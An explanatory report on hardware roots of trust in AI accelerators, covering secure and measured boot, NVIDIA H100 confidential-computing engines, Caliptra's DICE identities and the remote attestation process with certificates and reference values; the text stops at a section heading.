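# Hardware roots of trust in AI accelerators and the verification software that relies on them

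## What is a hardware root of trust?

A hardware root of trust is a small, protected part of a chip that holds a secret key, checks the first firmware the chip runs and signs statements about the chip's state. Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip and starts before the operating system's driver. Phones, laptops and servers have roots of trust, and so do recent AI accelerators, the data-centre chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Chip makers also supply verification software, which collects the signed statements and turns them into integrity claims, which are statements that a chip, its firmware, its software or its location is what someone says it is. Cloud customers want these claims before they send private data to a rented machine, and policy researchers have proposed that governments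 use them to check on exported chips.

### Why a computer cannot check itself

Suppose an administrator suspects that someone has altered the software on a server. Running a program on that server to inspect the other programs may not reveal the change, because an intruder who could alter those programs could probably also alter the inspecting program so that it prints "no changes found".

Moving the inspection from the operating system to the firmware does not solve the problem, because attackers can compromise firmware too. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of LoJax, malware discovered in August 2018. LoJax sat in the firmware that starts a computer, so it survived a reinstallation of the operating system, and virus scanners running in the operating system's kernel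 could not detect it. According to the report, an attacker who can exploit the firmware can most likely get round any security check that the firmware performs.

The checking therefore has to start from something that no software on the machine can change. This is usually hardware, as it is in AI accelerators, but *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) proposes a root of trust that needs only software and careful timing.

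### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same number, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, it is impractical to construct a file that gives a number chosen in advance. In this field, a measurement is the hash of a piece of code or configuration, recorded before the machine uses it.

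A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The holder combines the private key with a message to produce a digital signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the message, but not that the message is true.

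A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a particular holder. An accelerator's device identity key is a private key fixed in one chip at manufacture, and the vendor issues a certificate for the matching public key. With only the vendor's public key, anyone can check the certificate, take the chip's public key from it, and use that to check anything the chip signs.

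### What makes something a root

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, gives the most exact definition. Its *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) defines roots of trust as the system elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". NIST's glossary defines them more briefly as a "starting point that is implicitly trusted."

Neither definition requires a root of trust to be secure. A root is the part whose failure nothing else in the system would reveal, so a badly designed one still qualifies. TCG uses "trust" to mean an expectation of behaviour rather than approval, and remarks that people expect a bank to behave like a bank and a thief like a thief. Confidence in the root has to come from outside the machine, from expert evaluation of the design and from certificates that show a buyer who built it and how.

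The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) divides a root of trust into three roles. A root of trust for measurement hashes the first code and passes on the result. A root of trust for storage keeps measurements and private keys in memory that the rest of the machine can reach only through a fixed set of commands. A root of trust for reporting signs a digest of the stored measurements so that outsiders can rely on it.

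The jobs can be split between components. In an ordinary PC, the main processor takes the measurements, and a separate security chip stores and reports them. The connection between them then matters as much as either component, because a security chip that receives false measurements will still put a valid signature on them. TCG therefore provides for another certificate, in which an authority vouches for the physical link between the measuring and reporting components.

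### The first code and the first key

The first code a chip runs is stored in read-only memory (ROM), which is built into the chip's circuitry at the factory. Neither malware nor the vendor can rewrite it, so a bug in it may remain for the life of the chip. Bartock and colleagues identify this as the drawback of an immutable root. Designers usually respond by keeping the ROM code short and having it do little more than check and start the next piece of firmware, which the vendor can update.

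For this check, the ROM code needs the vendor's public key or some other way to recognise it. According to *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on finding flaws in root-of-trust firmware, designers store this key in the ROM itself, in fuses or in other memory that can be written only once.

Each chip stores its own secret in fuses, tiny elements that the factory can alter electrically once and that software cannot reset. The secret cannot go in the ROM, because every chip from the same production mask has identical ROM contents. Google's *Titan hardware chip* describes how each new Titan, the company's security chip for servers, makes a secret with its own random number generator and burns it into its own fuses. The machine on the production line records the matching public key but never receives the secret.

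From there, each stage checks the next before handing over control. Engineers call the result a chain of trust. Titan's start-up runs in this order:

1. Titan holds the server's main processor in reset, so that it cannot run anything.
2. Titan's ROM code tests the chip's memory, checks the signature on Titan's own firmware and loads it.
3. That firmware checks the signature on the server's start-up firmware, blocking access to it until the check succeeds.
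4. Titan releases the main processor, which starts the firmware that Titan has just checked.

In *Titan in depth*, Savagaonkar and Porter (2017) call the resulting property first-instruction integrity, meaning that Google knows what code the machine ran from the first instruction. Each stage in the chain depends on the ones before it, so if an attacker controls the first stage, the results of all later checks can't be trusted.

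### Refusing and recording

Secure boot is a start-up process that refuses to run firmware without a valid vendor signature. Measured boot instead records what the chip loaded, so that the chip can report it later. According to *TPMSpy* (2026), a paper on testing measured boot, secure boot verifies firmware before it runs and usually halts on failure, while measured boot gathers evidence for someone else to verify afterwards. Measured boot on its own does not keep malicious firmware from taking control. TCG states that a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately.

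Secure boot enforces the signer's rules inside the machine but gives a remote customer no evidence that it did so. It also accepts any firmware with a valid signature, including an older version with a known vulnerability. Recording a measurement of the firmware can show the customer exactly which version was loaded, but somebody must know which measurements are good.

The two work well together, and a record can also be used to keep a server off the network. Google encrypts the credentials that each server needs to join its network, and Titan decrypts them only if the measurements from start-up match a set policy. In Google's example, researchers find a flaw in version A of an operating-system kernel, so Google releases version B and issues new credentials tied to it. A server still running version A starts up normally but cannot decrypt its new credentials, so it receives no work.

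### A worked example with one register

A chip may load dozens of components and has little protected memory, so designers commonly fold all the measurements into one register. After a reset the register holds zero. Software can read it, but cannot write a value of its choice into it. It can only submit a measurement, whereupon the hardware applies a fixed rule:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

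TCG calls this operation "Extend". For example, a chip might have three firmware stages with measurements m1, m2 and m3. The ROM code measures stage one, stage one measures stage two, and stage two measures stage three, each before the measured code runs. An attacker could replace stage two with code whose measurement is x2.

| Step | Register, correct firmware | Register, altered stage two |
|---|---|---|
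| Reset | 0 | 0 |
| ROM measures stage one | A = hash(0, m1) | A = hash(0, m1) |
| Stage one measures stage two | B = hash(A, m2) | P = hash(A, x2) |
| Stage two measures stage three | C = hash(B, m3) | Q = hash(P, m3) |

Stage three is the same in both columns, but the final values C and Q differ because the change in stage two affects every later hash.

The attacker's code now has control, and the attacker wants the register to read C. The code can submit any number in place of m3 as the measurement of stage three. But to reach C, it needs a number y for which hash(P, y) = C, and finding one for a 256-bit hash would take about 2^256 attempts. Submitting further measurements only changes the register to other unpredictable values. Restarting the chip resets the register to zero, but the ROM code and stage one then run first again, and stage one records x2 before the attacker's code runs.

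An attacker can still compromise the system in two ways without changing the register's expected final value, C. If the attacker controls stage one, that stage can submit m2 but start the altered code. If the attacker leaves every file alone but exploits a bug in stage three an hour later, the register still reads C because nothing measured the change. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) accordingly classes both secure and measured boot as load-time integrity, which is separate from integrity while the system runs.

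When the register's value is wrong, it is hard to tell from that single number which measurement caused the mismatch. The machine therefore also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. The log needs no special protection because the verifier can repeat the hashing from it and compare the result with the register. If the two match, the log is accurate, and the verifier can evaluate each entry separately.

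Some designs also make the chip's keys depend on the measurements. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another TCG standard, combines the secret in the fuses with the measurement of the firmware to derive a new secret for that stage. As *Mjolnir* notes, modified firmware then gets different keys, so it cannot sign with the original ones.

### Integrity is not confidentiality

This section has so far covered integrity (whether anyone has altered the code) but not confidentiality (whether anyone can read the data). Even if an accelerator's firmware is flawless, the administrators of its host (the server it sits in, which has its own processor and operating system) may be able to read everything that passes through the host's memory.

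A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the host's operating system and administrators cannot read or change. Confidential computing means running a workload inside such an environment, with a way for the customer to verify it first. This verification depends on the root of trust, since the customer needs to know that the isolation is real before sending anything secret. The root of trust also depends on confidentiality, because if anyone reads the chip's private key, its signed claims about integrity can no longer be trusted.

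### Who checks the chip

In attestation, a device sends signed evidence of its identity and state to another party, which checks it. The evidence is an attestation report, a signed list of measurements that the device produces on request. The usual names for the parties come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published as RFC 9334.

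The device is the attester. The verifier is the party or service that checks the device's evidence against reference values. For an accelerator, these values are the measurements the vendor has published for correct firmware. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, such as a hospital that releases patient records to the machine or a regulator that accepts an exporter's declaration. An endorser, normally the manufacturer, vouches for what the device cannot show about itself, for instance by certifying that a private key exists only inside the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues observe that people generally use "root of trust" for exactly those components that need an endorsement because no evidence about them exists, which matches TCG's definition.

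One organisation can fill several of these roles, and AI accelerator vendors often do. NVIDIA certifies its chips, publishes their reference values and runs a remote service that acts as verifier. A customer who relies on that service's result trusts NVIDIA at every step.

The company describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". A valid certificate and matching measurements are good evidence that a system is authentic and unmodified, at least for the parts the chip measures. A hash cannot establish that the system is operating as intended, because firmware with an undiscovered bug still matches its reference value.

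A good result also does not settle what the relying party should do. Birkholz and colleagues mention a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A regulator has a similar problem, because a genuine accelerator with correct firmware may still have been shipped without a licence. Checking for that requires other data, such as sales records or the chip's location. Ping-based location verification is one way to check the location. A server in a known place times the chip's signed reply, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the distance between them.

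### From the TPM to the accelerator

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), typically a small separate chip on a computer's main board, spread these ideas. TCG's *TPM 2.0 Library* lists versions of the current generation from March 2013 to March 2026, and an international standard appeared in 2015. *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* (McCune and Altherr, 2017) explains that a TPM stores and signs what the processor sends it but does not control the start-up process. The machine can run without using the TPM until something requires one of its keys.

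Google designed the first Titan chips in 2014 and placed them between the processor and the memory that holds its start-up firmware. Titan can block access to that firmware and can hold the whole board in reset at any time. Google pairs Titan with machine-learning accelerators as well as ordinary processors.

If the root of trust is a separate chip, someone can tamper with the wires that connect it to the rest of the system. Google therefore also uses Caliptra, an open-source root of trust built into the same chip as the processor, GPU or TPU it protects. NVIDIA builds its own security processors into its GPUs.

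### Whom the root of trust has to resist

Most of this technology was developed to protect people who own or rent computers. Cloud customers use attestation to guard against intruders and the provider's own administrators. Google lists the potential attackers at its data centres as outsiders who have gained some access, employees with login rights, and employees or contractors who have physical access because they repair the machines. These are serious opponents, but they act against the wishes of the data centre's owner. Google has metal detectors at its data centres and requires several people to approve sensitive administrative actions, and a rogue technician has to get past these controls before reaching the chip.

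An export regulator uses attestation to check on the chip's owner. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that checking claims about chips in untrusted jurisdictions may be among the first uses of such hardware in AI governance. It adds that many foreign buyers would welcome a way to prove that they comply with their licences. Regulators worry about the other buyers, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates how well enforcement methods would work against well-funded entities with links to a state, firms that buy through shell companies, and brokers whose main business is passing chips on to forbidden customers.

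Such an owner can keep the chip on its own premises indefinitely, buy more chips to practise on, and control the site's security. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device in its own building and distrust the same model in someone else's. All the chips the regulator needs to verify are in other people's buildings. An owner who extracts the identity key from a single accelerator can use an ordinary computer to sign whatever report the regulator expects from that accelerator.

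## How is a root of trust built into an AI accelerator?

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs contain several small processors that do no AI computation. One starts the chain of trust, and the others load firmware, check commands or encrypt data entering and leaving the GPU. NVIDIA publishes overviews and some patents, but few details. When a developer asked on the company's forum how two of them work, the reply was "Unfortunately, we do not document these further" (*About CE and SEC2*).

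Much of what outsiders know comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study of the H100 GPU by a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University. The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the company's first with confidential computing. Because the team could not read the firmware or watch the engines directly, they modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record exchanges with the GPU, substituted their own copy of an encryption library to observe the closed-source software, and compared the results with the patents. They observed the messages between driver and chip, but their account of events inside the chip is partly inference.

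### From power-on to working firmware

The chain inside the GPU starts with the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, it boots from ROM as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own secure boot before the driver loads. It then helps to start the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. The full order on an H100 is:

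1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip checks the FSP's firmware.
2. The FSP's boot ROM checks the same firmware again and starts it.
3. The driver places two GSP firmware images in ordinary system memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first, with a hash, a public key and a signature.
4. The FSP copies the first image, checks its signature and starts it.
5. That image copies the second, which contains the GSP's main firmware, into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.
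6. The GSP starts SEC2, a security engine that NVIDIA designed for confidential computing.

In step 3 the firmware sits in memory that a hostile host can rewrite. This is safe as long as the FSP copies the firmware first and then checks the copy, because later changes to the original have no effect.

The FSP must already have a way to check the public key in the same message, because anyone can create a key pair, sign malicious firmware with it and send the matching public key. The Linux kernel documentation specifies the hash (SHA-384) and the signature (RSA with a 3,072-bit key) but does not explain how the FSP checks that the key is NVIDIA's. A common solution is to store a hash of the genuine key in ROM or fuses.

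Step 6 has the weakest evidence, an NVIDIA engineer's answer in a thread about how SEC2 relates to the H100's root of trust on the company's developer forum. Gu and colleagues could not observe the handover, which happens inside the chip.

SEC2's role in start-up has also changed between generations. In Ampere, the generation before Hopper, SEC2 ran the boot ROM and loaded the GSP's firmware in several stages. The kernel documentation describes no such role for SEC2 on Hopper or its successor, Blackwell. Yet Gu and colleagues found signs in NVIDIA's driver that a Blackwell GPU can start its GSP through SEC2. Different Blackwell products may start the GSP in different ways.

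After the chip checks its firmware, that firmware must stay unchanged while it runs. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that hardware prevents any change to loaded firmware until the next reset. An attacker could still exploit a bug in that firmware.

### What the engines do in confidential mode

NVIDIA's confidential computing requires the host to run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts and isolates from the host's operating system. The NVIDIA driver runs inside this virtual machine and must exchange data with the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. An attacker who controls the host can read or alter that traffic.

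The driver and the GSP therefore use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol, to agree on a shared secret. They then derive separate keys from this secret for each engine and type of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100.

| Engine | Work in confidential mode | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Manages the GPU, agrees on the shared secret | 6 |
| SEC2 | Sets up protected memory, checks signed commands, wipes memory | 6 |
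| Copy engines | Encrypt and decrypt data moving between host and GPU | 32 |

SEC2 appears to set aside most of the GPU's memory as a protected region and to switch the chip into confidential mode. The mode setting can persist in a memory chip attached to the GPU, and a change takes effect only after a reset. SEC2 can also trigger a reset that deletes all session keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible to the host, so the next customer can't read the previous customer's data.

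SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures, but it cannot encrypt. Its signals to the driver, such as a notice that it has finished wiping a block of memory, therefore cross the host unprotected, and an attacker there could alter them. Gu and colleagues found no clear reason for this limitation and reported it to NVIDIA.

The copy engines carry most of the data. An H100 has eight, counted as separately addressable queues. Each has four keys, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the operating system's kernel. The engines encrypt data leaving the protected region, and they decrypt incoming data and check it for tampering. Both ends also keep a counter that goes up with every message and is used in the encryption. If an attacker records a valid message and sends it again, the counter no longer matches and the check fails.

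The arithmetic units work on unencrypted data because they cannot compute on encrypted data. Once a unit has accessed the protected memory region, the hardware blocks it from accessing memory outside that region, so a malicious or faulty program cannot simply copy secrets out.

The host can normally also access a GPU through its control registers, small memory locations that configure the chip. In confidential mode, a hardware filter hides most of them. To test the filter, Gu and colleagues read all 4,194,304 positions in the H100's main register window with the mode off and then on. With the mode off, about 333,000 positions (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error code. With it on, only 1,042 did. The drop shows that the filter works, but NVIDIA does not document what most of those 1,042 registers do, so only NVIDIA can currently say whether they are harmless.

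### Where the signing keys come from

Each H100 has its own device identity key in its fuses, and NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. For Blackwell, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the factory fuses into the chip and that is "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". Google's Titan chip, discussed earlier, makes its own secret so that the production line never handles it. Neither NVIDIA's post nor Gu and colleagues' paper establishes whether NVIDIA's GPUs do the same. If equipment outside the GPU generates the key, a copy may exist elsewhere.

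The H100 does not sign its attestation reports with this key. It signs a certificate for a second key, called the attestation key, and uses that one for the reports. Gu and colleagues describe the GPU as mixing its fused secret with certain firmware measurements to produce the attestation key. They do not give the exact function, but the general form is:

seed = f(fused secret, firmware measurement)

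attestation key pair = generate(seed)

Here f is a one-way function, such as a keyed hash, so any change to the measured firmware produces an unrelated seed and key pair. If the firmware stays the same, the chip can compute the same key pair at every start and doesn't need to store it.

Secure boot should stop altered firmware from running, so the benefit of a key that changes with the firmware is easiest to see with two versions that NVIDIA has signed. Suppose an attacker uses a bug in version 1 to copy the attestation key, and NVIDIA fixes the bug in version 2. Version 2 has a different measurement and therefore a different key, which the attacker cannot work out from the stolen one. A verifier that stops accepting version 1 can trust the chip again. If the key did not depend on the firmware, the attacker could use the stolen key to sign false reports that the chip was running version 2.

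This only works if the early start-up code measures the firmware and blocks access to the fused secret before the firmware runs. If version 1 of the firmware could read that secret, an attacker who compromised version 1 could also compute the attestation key for every later version. The key does not change if an attacker exploits a bug in firmware that has already started.

The chip has to certify new attestation keys after every legitimate update, so an unfamiliar key isn't by itself a sign of tampering. To detect tampering, the verifier has to check the certificates and compare the reported measurements with the reference values.

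It is not certain which engine holds or uses these keys. Gu and colleagues conclude from the patents and their own evidence that only SEC2 can access the device identity key and that SEC2 produces the report. But they also tie the certificate for that key to the GSP's boot ROM and cite a 2023 NVIDIA talk that assigned attestation to the FSP. The engineer in the NVIDIA forum thread wrote that a partition of the GSP signs the messages. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference has no effect on security, since the customer has to trust all these engines anyway. That is fair for customers, but the difference matters a good deal to researchers looking for flaws, because the firmware that can use the signing key deserves the closest inspection.

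### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in one trusted environment | 1, or 8 with unencrypted links between them | Up to 8 | 72 |
| Host processors | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | 36 NVIDIA Vera |
| Processor-to-GPU traffic | Software encryption through shared memory | The same, or link encryption on supported systems | Link encryption |
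| GPU-to-GPU traffic | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Hopper's protection was strongest for a single GPU. The confidential virtual machine encrypts data and places it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it. Large AI models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper's eight-GPU mode encrypts traffic to the host but leaves NVLink unencrypted. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections could therefore read the data. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of NVLink encryption to performance.

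Blackwell added NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs. It also has hardware to encrypt the PCIe link directly and to let a GPU access the confidential virtual machine's memory once the two have established trust. This would remove the bounce buffer and the copying it requires, but the processor, firmware and drivers must all support it. Gu and colleagues note that both Hopper and Blackwell still used only the bounce buffer as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, and that initial Linux support for the direct method arrived in February 2026.

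NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, is a full rack that pairs each Vera processor with two Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA describes the 72 GPUs, 36 processors and their connections as a single security domain. According to NVIDIA's technical description of Vera Rubin, Vera supports confidential computing, but its predecessor Grace, used in NVIDIA's Blackwell racks, does not. A rack built on Grace therefore could not extend a trusted environment across its processors, regardless of what its GPUs supported.

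Vera Rubin encrypts PCIe and the links between GPUs, between processors, and between processors and GPUs. This protects against someone who taps a cable or connector inside the rack. The larger domain also contains more firmware, and a customer who relies on it has to trust all of that firmware.

The evidence for these generations is uneven. Gu and colleagues tested only the H100, and only one GPU at a time, because their system did not support the eight-GPU mode. The columns for Blackwell and Vera Rubin rest on NVIDIA's own descriptions. NVIDIA's March 2025 roadmap placed Rubin's successor, Feynman, in 2028 and listed memory and networking parts for it, but no new security features.

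### Roots of trust elsewhere on the board

The separate chip in step 1 of the H100's start-up is a Microchip CEC1736. NVIDIA calls this kind of chip an external root of trust, and calls a root of trust inside the device, such as the FSP, an internal one. The FSP's ROM repeats the external chip's check.

The NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread explained that the external chip controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware. The FSP can refuse bad firmware at start-up, but by then the good copy has been overwritten, whereas the external chip can reject the bad update before it reaches the flash. The external chip can also report on itself and on the contents of the flash through the server's management connections, without involving the host's operating system.

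The engineer considers the external chip the more fundamental root because it starts first. But the FSP's ROM is arguably more fundamental, because some boards don't have the chip, and if the chip fails to catch bad firmware, the ROM should still catch it. The customer has no comparable second check if the ROM or the fused key is at fault.

Servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own network connection that lets technicians monitor, update and restart the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that the effects can be "catastrophic" if the wrong people gain access to it. In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the controller from any path to customer data and give it only basic health information. They also disable the debugging port that engineers normally use to inspect a chip.

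Those restrictions protect the GPU from a compromised controller, but they do not protect the controller itself. To protect it, server makers can give the controller its own external root of trust, which checks the firmware before the controller runs it. Microsoft's Project Cerberus is designed to do this with a security chip that sits between a processor and its flash memory and inspects the traffic. OpenTitan, an open-source project that Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, offers a complete security chip that can do similar work.

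A GPU's attestation report does not cover the server's management controller, main processor or network cards. A customer who wants to know the state of the whole server has to collect evidence from those chips as well.

### Caliptra and its layered identities

Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that any chip maker can build into its products, in 2022. The same four companies form the project's technical committee and settle major questions by a three-quarters vote, according to *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project. The circuit design and firmware are public, and outside firms audit them. It is unclear how far this reduces a customer's dependence on the vendor, because the customer cannot easily confirm that the circuits in a finished chip match the published design.

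The root-of-trust block is small. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, gives its size as 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and for storing and moving keys. At a typical four transistors per gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, not counting memory, compared with 336 billion in a Rubin GPU. Its size is therefore unlikely to be the reason for leaving it out.

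Caliptra can start in two ways. In the original arrangement, Caliptra and the chip's own root of trust boot at the same time. Caliptra creates its identity keys, and the chip's own root of trust sends it measurements of the firmware elsewhere on the chip. This arrangement has the same weakness as the TPM described earlier, because Caliptra depends on the component that sends the measurements.

Version 2.0 added the Caliptra subsystem, in which the Caliptra core controls start-up. The core loads the firmware for a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit, which then runs the chip-specific code. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the core handles identity, secure boot, measured boot and attestation, while the control unit handles recovery and the rest of the platform. The chip maker can adapt the control unit's firmware without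 changing the core.

For its identities Caliptra uses DICE, the TCG scheme that ties a chip's keys to its firmware. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* follows TCG's names. The secret in the fuses is the Unique Device Secret, and the value that results from combining it with a measurement is the Compound Device Identifier. Each firmware stage receives only its own compound identifier, combines it with the measurement of the next stage, and passes on the result:

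identifier 1 = f(device secret, measurement of stage 1)

identifier 2 = f(identifier 1, measurement of stage 2)

Because f is one-way, stage 2 cannot compute the secrets of stage 1 or the hardware from its own secret. An attacker who takes over stage 2 gets the keys for that stage and later ones, but not the keys for earlier stages.

CHIPS Alliance's specification for Caliptra 2.0 lists four certificates, which correspond to four key pairs:

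1. The initial device identity (IDevID) comes from the device secret alone, and the manufacturer certifies it.
2. The local device identity (LDevID) also depends on a random value that the owner can program after delivery.
3. The first firmware alias (AliasFMC) adds the measurement of the first firmware that the vendor can change.
4. The runtime alias (AliasRT) adds the measurement of the firmware that runs from then on.

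Each key signs the certificate for the next, so a verifier can trace the last certificate back to the manufacturer's signature on the first, even though the manufacturer never sees the later keys. The second layer gives the owner some protection against a leak at the factory. Someone who copied the device secret during production could recreate the initial identity, but would also need the owner's random value to recreate the local one.

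NVIDIA's design follows the same pattern with fewer layers. Its device identity key corresponds roughly to the initial identity, and its attestation key to an alias.

A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures that these certificates have traditionally used, by calculating the private key from the public one. This is a problem for a root of trust because the owner of a chip cannot replace a secret in its fuses or code in its ROM. Version 2.0 of Caliptra added ML-DSA, a signature method that NIST standardised to resist such attacks, and extended the DICE identities to use it. Version 2.1, from autumn 2025, added ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on encryption keys. An attacker cannot use a quantum computer to forge signatures until one exists, but Bryankel points out that they could record encrypted data today and decrypt it then.

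### Other makers

Bryankel reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra but names no accelerator that contains it. NVIDIA helped found the project, but the root of trust in its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is its own FSP, so being a founder is not evidence of use either. The clearest evidence is Google's statement that it builds Caliptra into the chips Caliptra protects, including TPUs, but a customer would still need Google to confirm which TPU generations include it. Where Google pairs a TPU with a separate Titan chip, the chain of trust can start outside the TPU.

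Amazon Web Services builds the servers for its Trainium accelerators on its Nitro System, a set of separate cards and chips that handle networking, storage and security and check the server's firmware. Nitro can keep a tenant, or Amazon's own staff, from tampering with the server, but that doesn't mean each Trainium chip has its own identity. To get evidence about a particular accelerator, a customer would need either a key inside that accelerator or proof that Nitro can reliably identify the accelerator it is connected to.

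Microsoft designs the Maia accelerators and helped found Caliptra, but this does not establish that Maia chips contain the Caliptra block.

AMD launched its Instinct MI400 GPUs in July 2026 with an announcement that lists secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protections" (AMD, 2026). NVIDIA also describes secure boot and encrypted links for Blackwell. But AMD's announcement does not mention a device identity key, a signed report or the measurements that such a report would contain, and without those a remote customer cannot confirm that the secure boot took place. The announcement alone is therefore not enough to judge whether an MI400 could support the integrity claims that NVIDIA makes for its own GPUs.

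## How does a chip prove its identity and firmware to someone far away?

A customer who rents a GPU in a distant data centre cannot inspect it, so the customer's software sends the GPU a challenge and checks the signed reply. In the exchange that Gu and colleagues recorded on an H100, this software, the verifier, runs inside the customer's confidential virtual machine on the same server as the GPU. It can do all the checking itself or pass the evidence to a service that NVIDIA runs.

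### From request to verdict

The exchange runs in this order:

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a random 32-byte number that it uses only once.
2. It collects the GPU's certificates, checks them and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
3. It sends the nonce to the GPU and requests a report.
4. The GPU puts the nonce and its measurements into a report and signs it with its attestation key.
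5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. It reads the firmware versions in the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements.
7. It issues a verdict. If NVIDIA's service did the checking, the verdict is a signed token.

Without a nonce, an attacker could record a good report, install altered firmware and replay the recording to every later verifier. A 32-byte nonce has 2^256 possible values, so nobody can collect signed replies to all of them in advance.

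The driver and the GPU exchange messages in a format set by SPDM, the protocol they also use to agree on encryption keys. SPDM defines how one component requests certificates or signed measurements from another, so a verifier can query devices from different makers in much the same way. It does not determine which measurements are correct. The driver carries the messages and could drop or corrupt them, but if it alters the report, the signature no longer matches.

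An H100's report has 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component or setting. A separate block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the measurements cover the hardware configuration, its state after start-up, some settings that can change during operation, the VBIOS firmware stored on the GPU board, and the firmware that the driver loads at start-up.

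### Five certificates and their status

To check the signature, the verifier needs the GPU's public attestation key and evidence that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Five certificates provide that evidence.

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU, with its device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | GPU |
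| Provisioner | NVIDIA's model authority | Driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's root authority | Driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's root authority (itself) | The verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses its own copy. A root certificate signs itself, so an attacker who controlled the driver could create a false root and four false certificates below it, and every signature would be valid. The verifier's copy is an ordinary file that comes with the attestation software, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* suggests reinstalling the software if the file is missing. A customer therefore has to get that software from a trustworthy source.

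The attestation certificate also contains a firmware identifier, which must match the report. This check relies on the chip deriving its attestation key partly from its firmware.

Device certificates effectively never expire. Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs with an expiry date of 31 December 9999. If a GPU's key leaks, NVIDIA has to revoke the certificate. Verifiers check for revocation through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends a certificate's identifier to NVIDIA's status service, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". If NVIDIA has revoked a GPU's certificate, the troubleshooting guide recommends that the customer stop using the device and get a replacement.

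An attacker could replay an old "good" answer, so the verifier can include a nonce in this request too. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, a page on the verifier's settings, describes an option to turn the nonce check on or off. With the check off, an attacker who controls the network could hide a recent revocation for as long as the old answer remains valid. The status service also can't flag a stolen key until NVIDIA learns of the theft.

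### Where the reference values come from

NVIDIA generates a file of reference values, called a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), whenever it builds a driver or VBIOS release. It signs these files and distributes them through its RIM Service. For each GPU, the verifier downloads one RIM for the driver release and one for the VBIOS. It checks their signatures, certificates and revocation status, and confirms that no record has a value in both files. Then it compares each measurement with the allowed values in the files.

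The verifier downloads the reference files for the versions listed in the report, so an old release still matches its own reference values. A match shows that NVIDIA released the firmware, but the firmware could be two years out of date and have a well-known bug. NVIDIA can withdraw a release by revoking the certificate that signed its reference file, a use of the status service that NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes. Otherwise, the customer has to decide which versions are too old.

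A mismatch can occur without tampering. NVIDIA issued an advisory about one such case, which affects Hopper GPUs with repaired memory. The repair permanently switches off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, which changes the hardware measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so attestation fails on a sound GPU. NVIDIA recommends upgrading the driver. If the mismatch remains after the upgrade, the repair does not explain it.

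### Checking locally or through NVIDIA

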